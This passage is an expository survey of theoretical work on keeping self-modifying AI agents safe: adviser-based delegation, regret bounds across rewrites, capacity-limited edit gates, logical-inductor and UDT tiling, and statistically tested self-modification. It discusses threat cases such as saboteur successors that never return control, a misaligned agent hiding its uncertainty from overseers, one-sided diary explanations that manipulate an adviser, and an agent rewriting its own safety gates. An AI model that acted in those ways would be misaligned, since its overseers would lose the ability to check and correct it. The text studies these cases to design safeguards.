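| Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent | The true environment is among its models | The chance of asking tends to zero | Performance at least approaches the mentor's; certain unprecedented events are unlikely |
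| Plaut and colleagues' agent | The mentor's policy is simple enough to learn; its answers carry over to similar situations | In a share of rounds that tends to zero | Total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor tends to zero |
| Expanding safety envelope | Each hypothesis lists safe actions; safe exploration reveals enough | Never | An optimal policy, with no general regret bound |

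An agent that asks for help also has to recognize when it needs help. Kosoy's algorithm uses its hypotheses to decide this, but a trained neural network has no explicit list of them. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes experiments with a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. The two most successful methods were simple. One asked when the network wasn't confident in any action, and the other asked at random moments during play.

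### Can a human recognize a safe successor?

In the earlier example, one of the ten candidate successors, the saboteur, never gives back control. Suppose the adviser can recognize the saboteur and, when asked, installs one of the other nine at random. The agent has ten hypotheses, one for each candidate that might be the saboteur. Each delegation shows that another candidate is safe, unless the adviser repeats an earlier choice, so the agent would need about 25 delegations on average to see all nine. It could then find the best one by trying them, as with the slot machines, without ever installing the saboteur.

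Suppose the adviser can't tell the candidates apart. An adviser who picks one anyway might install the saboteur, which violates the first condition of sanity. An adviser who refuses them all violates the second condition if installing the best candidate is the optimal action. The theorem doesn't apply in either case.

A mistake by the adviser also affects what the agent learns. Under every hypothesis in which a modification is a trap, the adviser never makes it. If a human approves the modification once by mistake, the agent eliminates all those hypotheses and concludes that the modification is safe. Even if the human made the mistake on an isolated copy of the system and the damage went no further, the agent would still consider itself free to make the same change to itself.

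The bound also takes longer to become informative when the adviser is almost certain to refuse. If a sane adviser would install a highly capable successor with probability only one in a billion, $\varepsilon$ can be at most that large. In the earlier example, this raises the horizon at which the worst-case bound becomes informative from 345 million steps to about $2\times10^{16}$, which is more than 700 million years at one step per second.

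The agent may also misread a refusal. Kosoy gives the example of a person who declines to play chess against Garry Kasparov for $100. An AI that could beat Kasparov can't tell from the refusal whether the person expects to lose, doesn't want the money or objects to chess. Similarly, an adviser might reject a successor because it is dangerous or because it is hard to understand. An agent that learns only from the adviser's actions may have to avoid the successor in either case.

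### Taylor's objection and the diary

Taylor asked why anyone would assume such an adviser exists. To avoid catastrophes, the adviser would have to understand much of the AI's reasoning, including its model of the world. Kosoy agreed that this was a problem and described it in terms of *internal state*. People who carry out their own plans remember what they are doing and why. If an AI carries out the first half of a plan and then delegates, the adviser sees the result but not the thinking behind it. So an adviser who acts sanely alone may not do so when taking turns with an AI, even if the AI chooses exactly the actions the adviser would have chosen.

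Kosoy's remedy is a *diary* in which the adviser writes down as much of their reasoning as possible. The diary is part of the environment, so the AI learns to keep it the way the adviser does. When the AI delegates, the adviser can read what the AI has written and continue from there. Her model would include the assumption that writing in the diary has no side effects on the rest of the world.

Taylor replied that this covers only part of the problem, because the AI also changes the world in ways the adviser may not understand, as with the nuclear reactor. She thought having the AI first write out its plans would be essentially the same as making it transparent. Kosoy didn't dispute this. She was interested that transparency would follow from the learning method and a few mild assumptions, without a separate technique.

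The diary still leaves room for manipulation. Kosoy admits that an AI limited to explanations the adviser might have written could still list every argument the adviser could think of for a plan and none against it. She hoped to strengthen the method with ideas from *debate*, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. She also thought the diary deserved a formal analysis in which the adviser is a learner too, which the 2019 theorem doesn't include.

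Another critic imagined an AI that builds a self-replicating robot, which the adviser sees only as a complicated gadget. Kosoy answered as she had about the reactor. The critic then asked whether the method offers any safety beyond having a human review every action. Kosoy said that the current version more or less does the same job with fewer reviews. She would like the AI to do what the adviser would do on their "best day".

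That may be enough for a faster sorting routine or a well-understood upgrade, but no adviser, even at their best, has been able to design or check a successor far more intelligent than any human. The adviser can't foresee what such a successor will do and has to rely on some general property of its design, as the parent did in the proof-based approach. Löb's theorem doesn't stop a human from approving a successor without a formal proof, but then the approval is only as reliable as the human's judgement. Taylor wondered whether Kosoy was giving up on long-term predictions by the AI. Kosoy said she wasn't, but that where traps make testing impossible, the AI has to rely on what it learned from the adviser, which amounts to human judgement.

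The adviser's cooperation also doesn't help once a bad modification has gone through. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends his methods for training an agent that is still unsure of its objective, not for catching one that has acquired the wrong goals. So the adviser has to be right every time, and small error rates add up as they do in Yudkowsky's argument for proof.

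## Does the guarantee hold after the learner rewrites itself?

A regret bound for an algorithm $A$, even one that allows for an adviser, applies only while the agent runs $A$. If the agent switches to $B$ after 1,000 steps, the theorem doesn't bound the agent's regret from step 1,001 onwards.

It may not help much if every new version has a regret bound of its own. Suppose a slot-machine player has a bound of $10\sqrt T$ coins over $T$ pulls, but rewrites itself at regular intervals and starts learning afresh each time. With $k$ versions that run for $T/k$ pulls each, the bounds add up to

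$$k\times 10\sqrt{T/k}=10\sqrt{kT}.$$

Over a million pulls, the regret bound is 10,000 coins for a single version, 100,000 for 100 versions, and a million for 10,000 versions, which is the most the player could lose. A version that inherits its predecessor's records should do better, but the designers need a theorem about the whole sequence of versions to prove this.

A rewrite can also change what the agent can learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) points out that a self-modifying agent can change its update rule and hypothesis class, which regret guarantees take as fixed. Suppose an agent has tried each of two slot machines 50 times and found the left one better, then deletes the hypothesis that the right one is better. It no longer spends pulls testing the right machine, so by its own estimate it will earn more over the next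 few pulls. But if the right machine pays 0.1 coins more per pull on average, the agent forgoes an average of 0.1 coins on every later pull. It still runs a learning algorithm and keeps refining its estimate of the left machine, but no result can lead it to switch to the right one.

An agent that looked further ahead might refuse such an edit. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows that an agent built to maximize its utility at each step separately has an incentive to modify itself, while an agent that considers the effects of self-modification and judges them by its current utility function doesn't modify itself. These results assume that the agent knows what each modification would do. Regret bounds are needed for agents that still have to learn, and the paper doesn't show how such an agent could learn the effects of its modifications.

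### When self-modification enlarges the hypothesis class

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, first circulated in 2025 as *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*) gives a theorem about whole sequences of modifications. The learner receives $m$ labelled examples, drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and must find a classification rule for new examples from the same distribution. It can change its update rule, the rules it can represent, its architecture, its hardware or the way it selects edits. Like Schmidhuber's self-improving program, it makes a change only after proving that the change raises its utility, but it counts only the immediate gain.

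The guarantee is *distribution-free*. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and any $\delta$, some number of examples must be enough, whatever the distribution, to bring the learner's error rate within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule in its class with probability at least $1-\delta$. A fixed class allows this guarantee exactly when its VC dimension is finite, meaning there is a limit to how many inputs the class can label in every possible way. According to the paper, a self-modifying learner keeps the guarantee if and only if the union of all the classes it could reach has a finite VC dimension.

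If that dimension is at most $K$, then with high probability every reachable rule's error rate on the examples differs from its true error rate by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

It therefore doesn't matter which class the agent ends up in. If there is no such $K$, no number of examples is enough, because the number a learner needs grows with the VC dimension.

The limit on VC dimension has to apply to the union of all the classes the agent could switch to, not just to each class separately. A class that contains a single rule has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that can switch to any single-rule class after seeing its examples can always pick a rule that fits them perfectly, whatever the labels are. The formal proof limits each class separately and also assumes that all the classes lie within one family of limited capacity.

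The paper's example is a learner that classifies numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. It can raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this increases its utility. Polynomials of degree $d$ can label any $d+1$ points in every possible way, so a higher degree can fit more of the examples, including mislabeled ones.

Suppose the true rule is whether the number is positive, the examples come from 2,000 equally likely points, and a few labels are wrong. A learner limited to straight lines would learn the rule well from 1,000 examples. A learner that has gradually raised its polynomial degree to 1,999 scores better on those examples, but about 61% of the points don't appear among them, and it can give these points any labels without affecting its score. If it gets half of them wrong, its error rate is about 30%. More data won't help if the degree grows in proportion, since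 for any number of examples there is a distribution with twice as many points.

Changing the hardware can have a similar effect. Rules of the form "label a number positive if it is at least $k$" have a VC dimension of 1 and are easy to learn. But a successor with ten bits of memory can distinguish only 1,024 values of $k$, so it can't learn the others however many examples it sees.

The paper also proves that self-modification can destroy learnability under any "reasonable" utility function, provided that an edit that adds capacity and fits the data is always available. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the definition of "reasonable" includes a bonus that rises with the capacity of the class, so the agent values capacity for its own sake and will keep adding it.

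### Two gates

To preserve the guarantee, the paper proposes accepting an edit only if it passes two gates. The new class must stay within a family of capacity at most $K$, and the error rate on a separate validation sample must fall by a set margin. The margin is wide enough to allow for chance variation in the sample, so with high probability every accepted edit lowers the true error rate by at least some amount $\tau$. If the error rate starts at 0.40, the best rule in the family has an error rate of 0.30, and $\tau$ is 0.01, the agent can make at most ten edits.

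In Yudkowsky's argument for proof, each rewrite adds its own chance of disaster. Here a single failure probability covers all the edits, because the margin allows for luck across the whole family at once. The cap $K$ can also rise with the number of examples $m$. If $K=\sqrt m$, the cap grows from 100 at 10,000 examples to 1,000 at a million, while $\sqrt{K/m}$ falls from 0.1 to about 0.03. An agent can therefore keep expanding its capacity as long as that capacity grows more slowly than its data.

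One experiment gave the learner 150 training examples and 60 validation examples, flipped 35% of the labels at random and allowed polynomials up to degree 30. A learner that accepted any increase in capacity that didn't worsen its fit ended with a test error of 0.409, against 0.350 with the two gates, the capacity cap and the validation margin. With so many flipped labels, no rule could be expected to do much better than 0.35. But if the experiment measured capacity as the degree plus one, the cap of 31 ruled out none of the allowed polynomials, and the whole improvement came from the validation margin.

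Wang and colleagues describe another small experiment, in which the class stays fixed and one learner trains for longer than the other. The learners' accuracy was almost the same, at 0.915 and 0.917, but the gap between test loss and training loss was 0.058 after the longer training and 0.030 after the shorter. Both learners then received the same small set of corrections. Accuracy on new cases of the same kind improved by 0.0044 after the longer training and by 0.0050 after the shorter. The reported uncertainties are more than five times as large as this difference, so the result is at best a hint that longer training makes a learner harder to correct.

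The gates are also part of the system, and they are useless if the agent can rewrite them. Wang and colleagues suggest either enforcing them from outside, for example in hardware, or applying the same rule to edits of the gates as to other edits. Under the first option, one part of the system never modifies itself, and the guarantee depends on the agent being unable to tamper with it. The second option is a form of tiling, since each version must approve only successors that keep the criterion. If the rule required a proof that the next version's own proofs are sound, the Löbian obstacle would return.

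Classification also leaves out much of what makes a successor dangerous. The examples come from the same distribution whatever the learner does, so a bad edit doesn't affect what it sees next and can't lead it into a trap. The designers can also set aside a validation sample in advance. An agent that installs a successor has no comparable sample, because the successor will face situations its parent never encountered.

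Even for classification, the theorem is a worst-case result, and large neural networks often perform well on new data although their capacity far exceeds what such theorems allow. The paper answers that the risk builds up over hundreds of edits. That may be true, but the experiment with polynomials of degree 30 or less is weak evidence for it.

### Successors that don't fit in the hypothesis class

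Designers don't need a separate theorem about programs that change themselves if they treat the learner $A$'s switch to its rewritten successor $B$ as one of $A$'s actions, and everything $B$ does afterwards as the environment's response. Kosoy does this both when she treats self-modification as a trap and when she treats it as a game. $A$'s regret then includes any loss that $B$ causes. The bound for $A$ still holds if $A$'s hypothesis class is learnable and includes a hypothesis that describes $B$ correctly.

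If $B$ is more complex than $A$, the class can't contain an exact description of $B$, so the setting is nonrealizable. David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* adds a logical difficulty: an agent with a perfect model of itself could look up what it was about to do and then do the opposite.

Two agents that model each other have a similar problem. If a parent simulates its successor, and the successor simulates the parent, neither simulation ever finishes. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein avoid the loop with a *reflective oracle*, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Every agent has to use the same oracle, which would be unlikely if their designers were unrelated. A parent could give its successor the same oracle, but a real computer could at best approximate one.

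The designers could also accept that every hypothesis is somewhat wrong and let the bound grow with the error. If $d$ is the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis, the bound takes the form

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le R(T)+d\,T.$$

Kosoy cites a result of this kind for a related model of reinforcement learning. If the parent's best description of its successor is off by 0.05, the bound allows an extra loss of 50,000 units over a million steps. The bound never requires the average loss per step to fall below 0.05, however much the parent observes.

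### Performance in the worst compatible world

*Infra-Bayesianism* is Kosoy's theory of learning with incomplete models, each of which is a set $\Phi$ of possible environments. Regret compares the worst result the agent could have in $\Phi$ with the best result that any policy could guarantee there:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\Phi,T)=\max_{\pi'}\min_{\mu\in\Phi}E_{\mu,\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]-\min_{\mu\in\Phi}E_{\mu,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

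Suppose again that the parent's model is that one successor earns at least 0.8 units per round, while the parent earns 0.6 by itself. A policy that uses this successor guarantees 8,000 units over 10,000 rounds. If the parent's regret is at most 316 units, the parent's expected total is at least 7,684 units in every environment that fits the model. The parent can consider many incomplete models at once, and the bound holds for each one that is true.

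Kosoy has proved that such learning is possible for slot machines whose odds are only partly specified. She has also proved it for environments with finitely many hidden states, if the agent can get from any state to any other under every outcome the model allows. A permanent successor violates this condition, so the theorem helps only with successors that the parent can withdraw. Matolcsi notes that neither the classical theory nor the infra-Bayesian one has a good account of traps.

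He calls the present guarantees "pretty weak", mainly because they compare the agent with a worst case. If the successor in the example actually earns 0.95 per round, the parent can waste 0.15 per round and still have no regret under that model, because it earns the guaranteed 0.8. Only a true model with a higher guarantee would rule out the waste.

Matolcsi shows that this can let the bad habit from his earlier example persist, in which the agent takes the wrong action as long as the results alternate. Suppose a bad result gives the agent a loss of 0.6 and a wrong action adds a loss of 0.2. An imagined adversary with full control of the results could trigger the habit by alternating them, for an average loss of $0.3+0.2=0.5$ per round. But it would do more harm by making every result bad, for a loss of 0.6 per round, so the habit doesn't make the agent's worst case worse. If the adversary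 has only partial control, chance soon breaks the pattern. The agent can therefore have low regret under every incomplete model of a slot machine and still act wrongly forever in a world where the results alternate.

A richer class of models can rule out the habit, even if the models aren't exact. Suppose the habit is instead a response to bad results in exactly those rounds whose number isn't divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any larger square, which is about 61% of rounds. A model might require only that every fourth and every ninth result be good, which lets the adversary choose the results in the other 67% of rounds. If the adversary makes all of these bad, the agent loses 0.40 per round, compared with about 0.56 if the adversary follows the pattern and triggers the habit. The adversary would now choose the pattern, so the habit causes regret, and a learner with low regret under this model can't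 have it.

The guarantee therefore depends on whether the agent's models explain most of the good things that happen to it. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. The rain stops, the agent finds a coin in its pocket, and none of its models explains this much good luck. The bound then no longer gives it a reason to keep its hand off the stove. Similarly, an agent might lose its protection against a self-modification it already knew to be harmful, just because other things were going unexpectedly well.

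A model that limits the average loss from everything the agent can't explain wouldn't solve the problem. A limit over any fixed period can turn out to be false, and a limit over the agent's whole life makes the model depend on the horizon, which the definition of learnability doesn't allow. Matolcsi shows why with a hypothetical stove that burns the agent for half the agent's life and then turns things to gold. The agent can test this hypothesis only by getting burned for half its life. It would face the same choice with a successor that promises to do badly for half the horizon and brilliantly afterwards.

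Kosoy replied that a natural algorithm with a good bound would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis favoured it. She tried to strengthen the criterion to exclude unmotivated touching by requiring the agent to converge on a policy that stays optimal when the world contains a little noise. This failed because two incomplete models can both be true without any policy being optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that such an agent may have to touch the stove from time to time, since it can never be certain that touching it has no benefit. A burned hand may be acceptable for the sake of continued learning, but an agent can't install a permanent successor from time to time just to check whether doing so has a benefit.

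### Improving without replacing the algorithm

Kosoy also proposes the *metacognitive agent*, which would improve how it learns while its basic algorithm stays the same. The idea developed from Turing reinforcement learning, in which agents can also run programs and learn from their outputs. She changed the name because "reinforcement learning" suggests that the environment is learnable, and she wants these agents to deal with traps as well.

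The definition of regret for such an agent has to account for what the agent can compute. Suppose a lock's 60-bit code is the output of a program that takes an hour to run. If the model leaves out the program, the code could be anything, and an agent that never opens the lock has no regret. If regret is measured against an agent that already knows the output of every program, even an hour's delay adds to it. Kosoy measures it against an agent that doesn't know the output but can run the program, so low regret requires opening the lock after about an hour. She argues that this criterion is more demanding than the ordinary infra-Bayesian one but should still be feasible, unlike knowing every output in advance.

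The agent could also learn how to learn. Suppose it faces a long series of locks with 20-bit codes. If it knows nothing about the codes, it needs about 524,000 attempts per lock on average. It then discovers that every code is the output of one of 1,000 short programs. If it tries those programs' outputs first, it needs about 500 attempts per lock on average.

Kosoy's definition of *recursive metalearning*, which she presented in a 2023 talk, is meant to capture this sort of improvement. Each hypothesis $\Theta$ comes with a prior over more specific versions of $\Theta$, which guides the agent's further learning if $\Theta$ is true. The *metahypothesis* $M(\Theta)$ is the claim that this prior is correct. Let $C(\Theta)$ measure the complexity of a hypothesis. An agent is recursively metalearning if it meets two conditions:

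1. It has a good enough regret bound for its hypothesis class, where the bound for each hypothesis may depend on that hypothesis's complexity.
2. For every $\Theta$ in the class, $M(\Theta)$ is also in the class, and $C(M(\Theta))\le f(C(\Theta))$ for some slowly growing function $f$, such as a polynomial.

In the locks example, $\Theta$ is the discovery that the codes come from short programs, and learning $M(\Theta)$ lets the agent use this discovery to search for the next code. Since $M(\Theta)$ is also a hypothesis in the class, it has a metahypothesis of its own, and the process can repeat. All this happens in the agent's beliefs, so a theorem about the original algorithm still applies.

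However, the guarantee may weaken with each repetition. If $f$ squares the complexity, a hypothesis of complexity 10 leads to metahypotheses of complexity 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. A regret bound that grows with complexity could become useless after a few rounds, so a long series of improvements would need an $f$ that grows much more slowly.

A metahypothesis can refer to the programs that represent the agent's own beliefs. Kosoy uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one belief is consistent with this self-reference. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise in the same way, because the agent treats a claim about itself as one more hypothesis and learns from experience whether to rely on it.

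### Looking for traps in simulation

Kosoy also sketches how a metacognitive agent might handle traps. The agent starts with a prior whose predictions it can compute but which no algorithm can learn, because some of the environments contain traps. It runs this prior as a program to simulate possible worlds. Mistakes in the simulations do no harm, so the agent can try every action and look for a simple description of which actions are safe in the long run. A second algorithm then uses this description to act in the real world, where exploration is risky. As observations come in, the agent updates its beliefs and repeats the simulations.

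The resulting guarantee would be *opportunistic*: if the agent's beliefs at any point allow a useful description of this kind, the agent finds it and acts on it. In the earlier three-door example, simulation would show that reading the sign behind the safe door reveals which of the other doors is a trap. In the two-button example, simulation would show only that each button is disastrous in one of the two environments, so the guarantee would be vacuous. If a parent's prior describes saboteurs accurately, the parent could likewise discover a test that exposes a saboteur before the saboteur takes control. But the simulations come from the parent's beliefs, so they can't reveal a kind of sabotage that the prior leaves out.

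Most of this is still a plan. Kakutani's theorem establishes that the self-consistent beliefs exist, but Kosoy gives no algorithm that satisfies her definition of recursive metalearning and no regret bound for the treatment of traps. She suggests existing work on learning finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states, as one starting point. Known algorithms can identify an automaton with a number of queries polynomial in its number of states if the learner can run the automaton on inputs of its choice and receives a counterexample whenever its current guess is wrong. A metacognitive agent can run programs, but it would need some other source of counterexamples.

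No one has shown that such an agent always has more to learn, either. Kosoy conjectures that every true hypothesis about computation has a more specific true one that the agent couldn't reach just by adding finitely many observed outputs to the original. She thinks this is very probable.

The proposal also assumes that running most programs has no harmful and irreversible side effects. This is reasonable for arithmetic or a search for lock codes, but much less so for a highly capable successor, which the agent would have to run to learn what it does. If the agent replaces its own basic algorithm or hands control to a separate program, the bound again depends on whether the agent's hypotheses describe the new program well enough and whether the agent can undo the change.

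## Is there a guarantee between proof and regret?

A regret bound gives the same figure for every candidate successor, and the agent may be unable to prove that a particular one is safe. Without a proof, the agent can still judge a candidate by working out what to expect from it, or the system can test the candidate before switching to it.

### How a logical inductor trusts its later beliefs

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements. A logical inductor works like a market in which the traders are efficient programs. The probability of a statement is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. The inductor sets its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

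The market also prices uncertain quantities, such as the total reward from a plan. Write $E_t[X]$ for the inductor's expectation of $X$ on day $t$, and let $f(t)$ be a later day. As $t$ grows, the difference between the two sides of

$$E_t[X]\approx E_t\big[E_{f(t)}[X]\big]$$

tends to zero. Suppose the inductor kept valuing plans at 0.60 while expecting to value them at 0.65 a week later. A trader could buy at 0.60 and sell at about 0.65 again and again, with no limit to its profit. To prevent this, the inductor has to raise its present estimate to 0.65.

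The proof-based parent needed much stronger trust, because it had to prove that whatever its child proves is true. The inductor only has to expect that its later estimate won't be too high or too low on average, which Löb's theorem doesn't prevent. If it gives equal probability to a later estimate of 0.9 and one of 0.3, its present estimate should be 0.6.

### A tiling theorem for logical inductors

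This trust leads to a tiling theorem. An agent chooses 0 or 1 at every step forever, and a known formula turns the whole sequence of choices into a utility between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the utility of each choice, assuming that it makes all later choices itself, and takes the one with the higher estimate. The theorem shows that, in the limit, the agent never expects to gain by handing its next $c$ choices to another program, $B$. The theorem rescales utility as time goes on, because otherwise late choices would matter so little that any two programs would look equally good.

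The proof extends the agent's trust one choice at a time:

1. The agent expects as much from "whatever I choose" as from the particular action it will in fact choose. By its own decision rule, that action looks at least as good as $B$'s, so the agent sees no gain in handing over one choice.
2. Now suppose $B$ has already made one choice. The agent's present expectation equals its expectation of what it will think at that point, and it will then think its own choice at least as good as $B$'s. Handing over two choices therefore looks no better than handing over one.
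3. The same argument works for three choices, and so on up to $c$.

The equality in the first step is an assumption, and it has to hold even when $B$'s choices led to the present situation. So the agent must be good at evaluating situations it would never have brought about itself. This is a strong requirement, because an agent gets no feedback about actions it never takes, and rewriting its own source code is usually one of them.

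The equality can also fail outright, as in an environment that predicts which of two actions the agent will choose, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other. The agent expects 0 from whichever action it chooses, but it can't tell beforehand which one that will be, so it expects ½ from each particular action. If the environment keeps predicting the old version's choice after a rewrite, the agent has a good reason to rewrite itself.

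The number $c$ has to stay fixed because the agent must judge every possible recent history correctly, and there are $2^c$ of them. Ten choices give 1,024 histories, and 100 choices give about $10^{30}$. If $c$ grew with time, new histories could appear faster than the agent learned to judge the old ones. A swimmer might be sure she could reach a distant island by swimming steadily, yet sensibly stay ashore because she isn't sure she would keep swimming.

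The most serious restriction is that the agent must be able to work out $B$'s choices in advance with little computation, so $B$ can't react to its surroundings or do anything the agent couldn't simulate. But an agent usually wants a successor to do things it can't simulate. The theorem can therefore justify keeping control from a simpler program, but not handing it to a more capable one. It also holds only in the limit, so it doesn't cover an agent that has to decide at a particular time.

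### Tiling by expected utility

Demski and colleagues look for a theorem that doesn't require the agent to simulate its later self. In their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to change what that later self does.

Agents that maximize expected utility in the ordinary way sometimes fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $0.5\times100-0.5\times10=45$ dollars. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $10, so the later self refuses. The earlier self would therefore want to rewrite the later self so that it pays.

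*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict. The agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. In one version, it picks its complete policy in a single calculation. It then has no reason to modify itself if its utility depends only on how it behaves, but this achieves little because its later self has nothing left to decide. In UDT 1.0, the agent works out each response separately, when it needs it.

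The main theorem is that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modification to the best action that leaves it as it is. It has five assumptions:

1. *Limited Self-Modification.* Each modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response can't be another modification.
2. *Fine-Grained Fairness.* A modification has the same expected utility as pretending to make it and later giving the response it would have forced.
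3. *Faith in Joint Argmax.* The agent expects at least as much from whatever response its later calculation selects as from the best response it could specify now.
4. *Action Coordination.* The later response that looks best by itself is also best in combination with the agent's best present action.
5. *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, although it needn't know what it will choose.

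Suppose a robot could solder its circuits so that it has to turn left at the next junction. Fine-Grained Fairness makes this worth as much as pretending to solder and then turning left, which can't be better than the best present action followed by the best turn. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the robot expects to do at least as well by leaving the turn to a later calculation that considers both decisions together. The last two assumptions ensure that its later self, which considers only the turn, reaches the same answer, so the robot gains nothing by soldering.

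Without Action Coordination, the agent may have a reason to modify itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button on two occasions that it can tell apart. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2. It may therefore press red both times, although it would earn twice as much if it could force itself to press green both times.

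The theorem covers each modification separately, as a proof about a successor does, and it involves no learning period. But Faith in Joint Argmax is a very demanding condition. Suppose a chess program's beliefs give the best of 40 legal moves a 90% chance of winning, but the program hasn't yet searched for that move. The condition requires it to value "the move I will find" at 90% or more before it searches. Demski and colleagues admit that this nearly violates the principle that an agent can't foresee its successor's choices. The condition also sets only a minimum, so an agent that overrates its later self satisfies it and may reject a modification that would have prevented a mistake.

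Demski and colleagues expect that a realistic theorem for learning agents would still have to restrict self-modification, because an agent can't learn the value of a permanent change from what it observes in finite time. They call their results mathematical sketches.

The researcher who lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling nevertheless prefers probabilistic results like these, because they may be strong enough, their solutions look less suspicious, and maximizing expected value describes agents better. The point about suspicious solutions seems fair, since none of the five assumptions is as odd as the unspecified number in parametric polymorphism.

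### Learned estimates in place of self-knowledge

A logical inductor might supply the beliefs this theorem needs, but its early beliefs can be almost anything, and a UDT agent acts on its early beliefs. Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) describes another possible improvement, Garrabrant's idea for letting instances of a UDT agent communicate.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an undated and apparently unreviewed manuscript, replaces exact self-knowledge with estimates. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most $\varepsilon$, no modification can look more than $\varepsilon$ better than staying unchanged, because the proof doesn't amplify the error. Errors in Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure add to this bound. With errors of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, no modification can look more than 0.04 better. Given further conditions on how the agent learns,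 the average size of these errors tends to zero over a long run.

That is the same kind of guarantee as sublinear regret, and it has the same weakness. The agent may still occasionally strongly prefer a bad modification, and a single permanent bad modification is enough to cause the harm.

Without extra assumptions about how its actions interact, the manuscript's agent has to try every pair of present and later actions infinitely often, though increasingly rarely. It doesn't have to permanently modify itself, because it can pretend to make the change and then respond as the change would have forced it to. But if one of its ordinary actions is a trap, it will try that action too. A learning agent therefore doesn't need the implausible self-knowledge, but it loses the assurance about any particular decision.

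### From a proof of benefit to a test

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* (2003) rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is more useful than leaving its code unchanged and continuing to search for something better. It can deal with chance if its axioms contain a probabilistic model. According to *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the practical difficulty is finding such a model and proof for a complex learning system.

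High-confidence policy improvement, which Philip Thomas and colleagues published in 2015, replaces the proof with a statistical test. The algorithm keeps its present policy unless the data show, with high probability, that a new one performs well enough. Related *Seldonian* algorithms let designers set other conditions, such as a limit on some kind of harm, and return no solution if the data don't support one.

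The statistical Gödel machine handles each modification in four steps:

1. The agent proposes a modification and may try it out on development data.
2. The system freezes the old and new versions and fixes the scoring rule, the number of examples $n$ and the permitted error probability $\alpha$.
3. It runs both versions on the same fresh examples and records the difference in their scores.
4. It adopts the new version only if the average gain is large enough.

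When scores lie between 0 and 1, one valid rule is to require an average gain above

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 examples and $\alpha=0.025$, the new version has to score at least 0.086 higher on average. A version that is not a real improvement passes with probability at most $\alpha$. Unlike a regret bound, this guarantee applies to one particular candidate.

### Dividing an error budget

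If the agent tested every modification at the 5% level, it could wrongly accept about 50 out of 1,000 useless modifications. Wu and colleagues therefore set a total error budget $\delta$ and divide it among the tests. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most $\delta$. This holds even if the agent chooses each modification based on earlier results, as long as each test is valid given that history.

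With a budget of 5% and 100 planned tests, each test can have an error probability of 0.05%. If nobody knows how many tests there will be, test number $k$ can have

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

These amounts never add up to more than $\delta$, because $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}=\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}$. Later tests are stricter and need more examples. To detect a true average gain of $\mu$ with probability at least $1-\beta$, it is enough to have

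$$n>\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

The table uses a budget of 5%, a gain of 0.1 and a 90% chance of detecting it.

| Test number | Permitted error probability | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 3,700 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 5,000 |
| 1 million | $5\times10^{-14}$ | 9,900 |
| 1 billion | $5\times10^{-20}$ | 13,400 |

The billionth test needs fewer than six times as many examples as the first. Smaller gains take many more examples to detect, 100 times as many for a gain of 0.01. Even so, the test needs far less data than the 5.9 billion steps it takes for UCRL2's regret bound to become informative in a 20-state environment, because it only compares two frozen versions on independent examples.

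If the number of examples per test can't grow, later tests miss more and more improvements. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, a test with at most 512 observations had a 29% chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 at a significance level of 5%, but only a 4.6% chance at the stricter level used for the tenth test. At that stricter level, no test with the same limits could have had more than a 14.6% chance. They also prove that, in settings like this one, a system that never collects more than a fixed amount of evidence per test will accept only finitely many modifications. The proof gives no useful estimate of when the system will stop accepting them.

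In the experiments, the statistical Gödel machine's advantage depends on what it is compared with. In a small numerical problem, a system that adopted any change with a higher score on eight examples made at least one mistaken change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The statistical Gödel machine made none, but needed about nine times as many comparisons. Testing each change separately at 5%, with no shared error budget, also produced no mistakes and needed fewer comparisons than the statistical Gödel machine.

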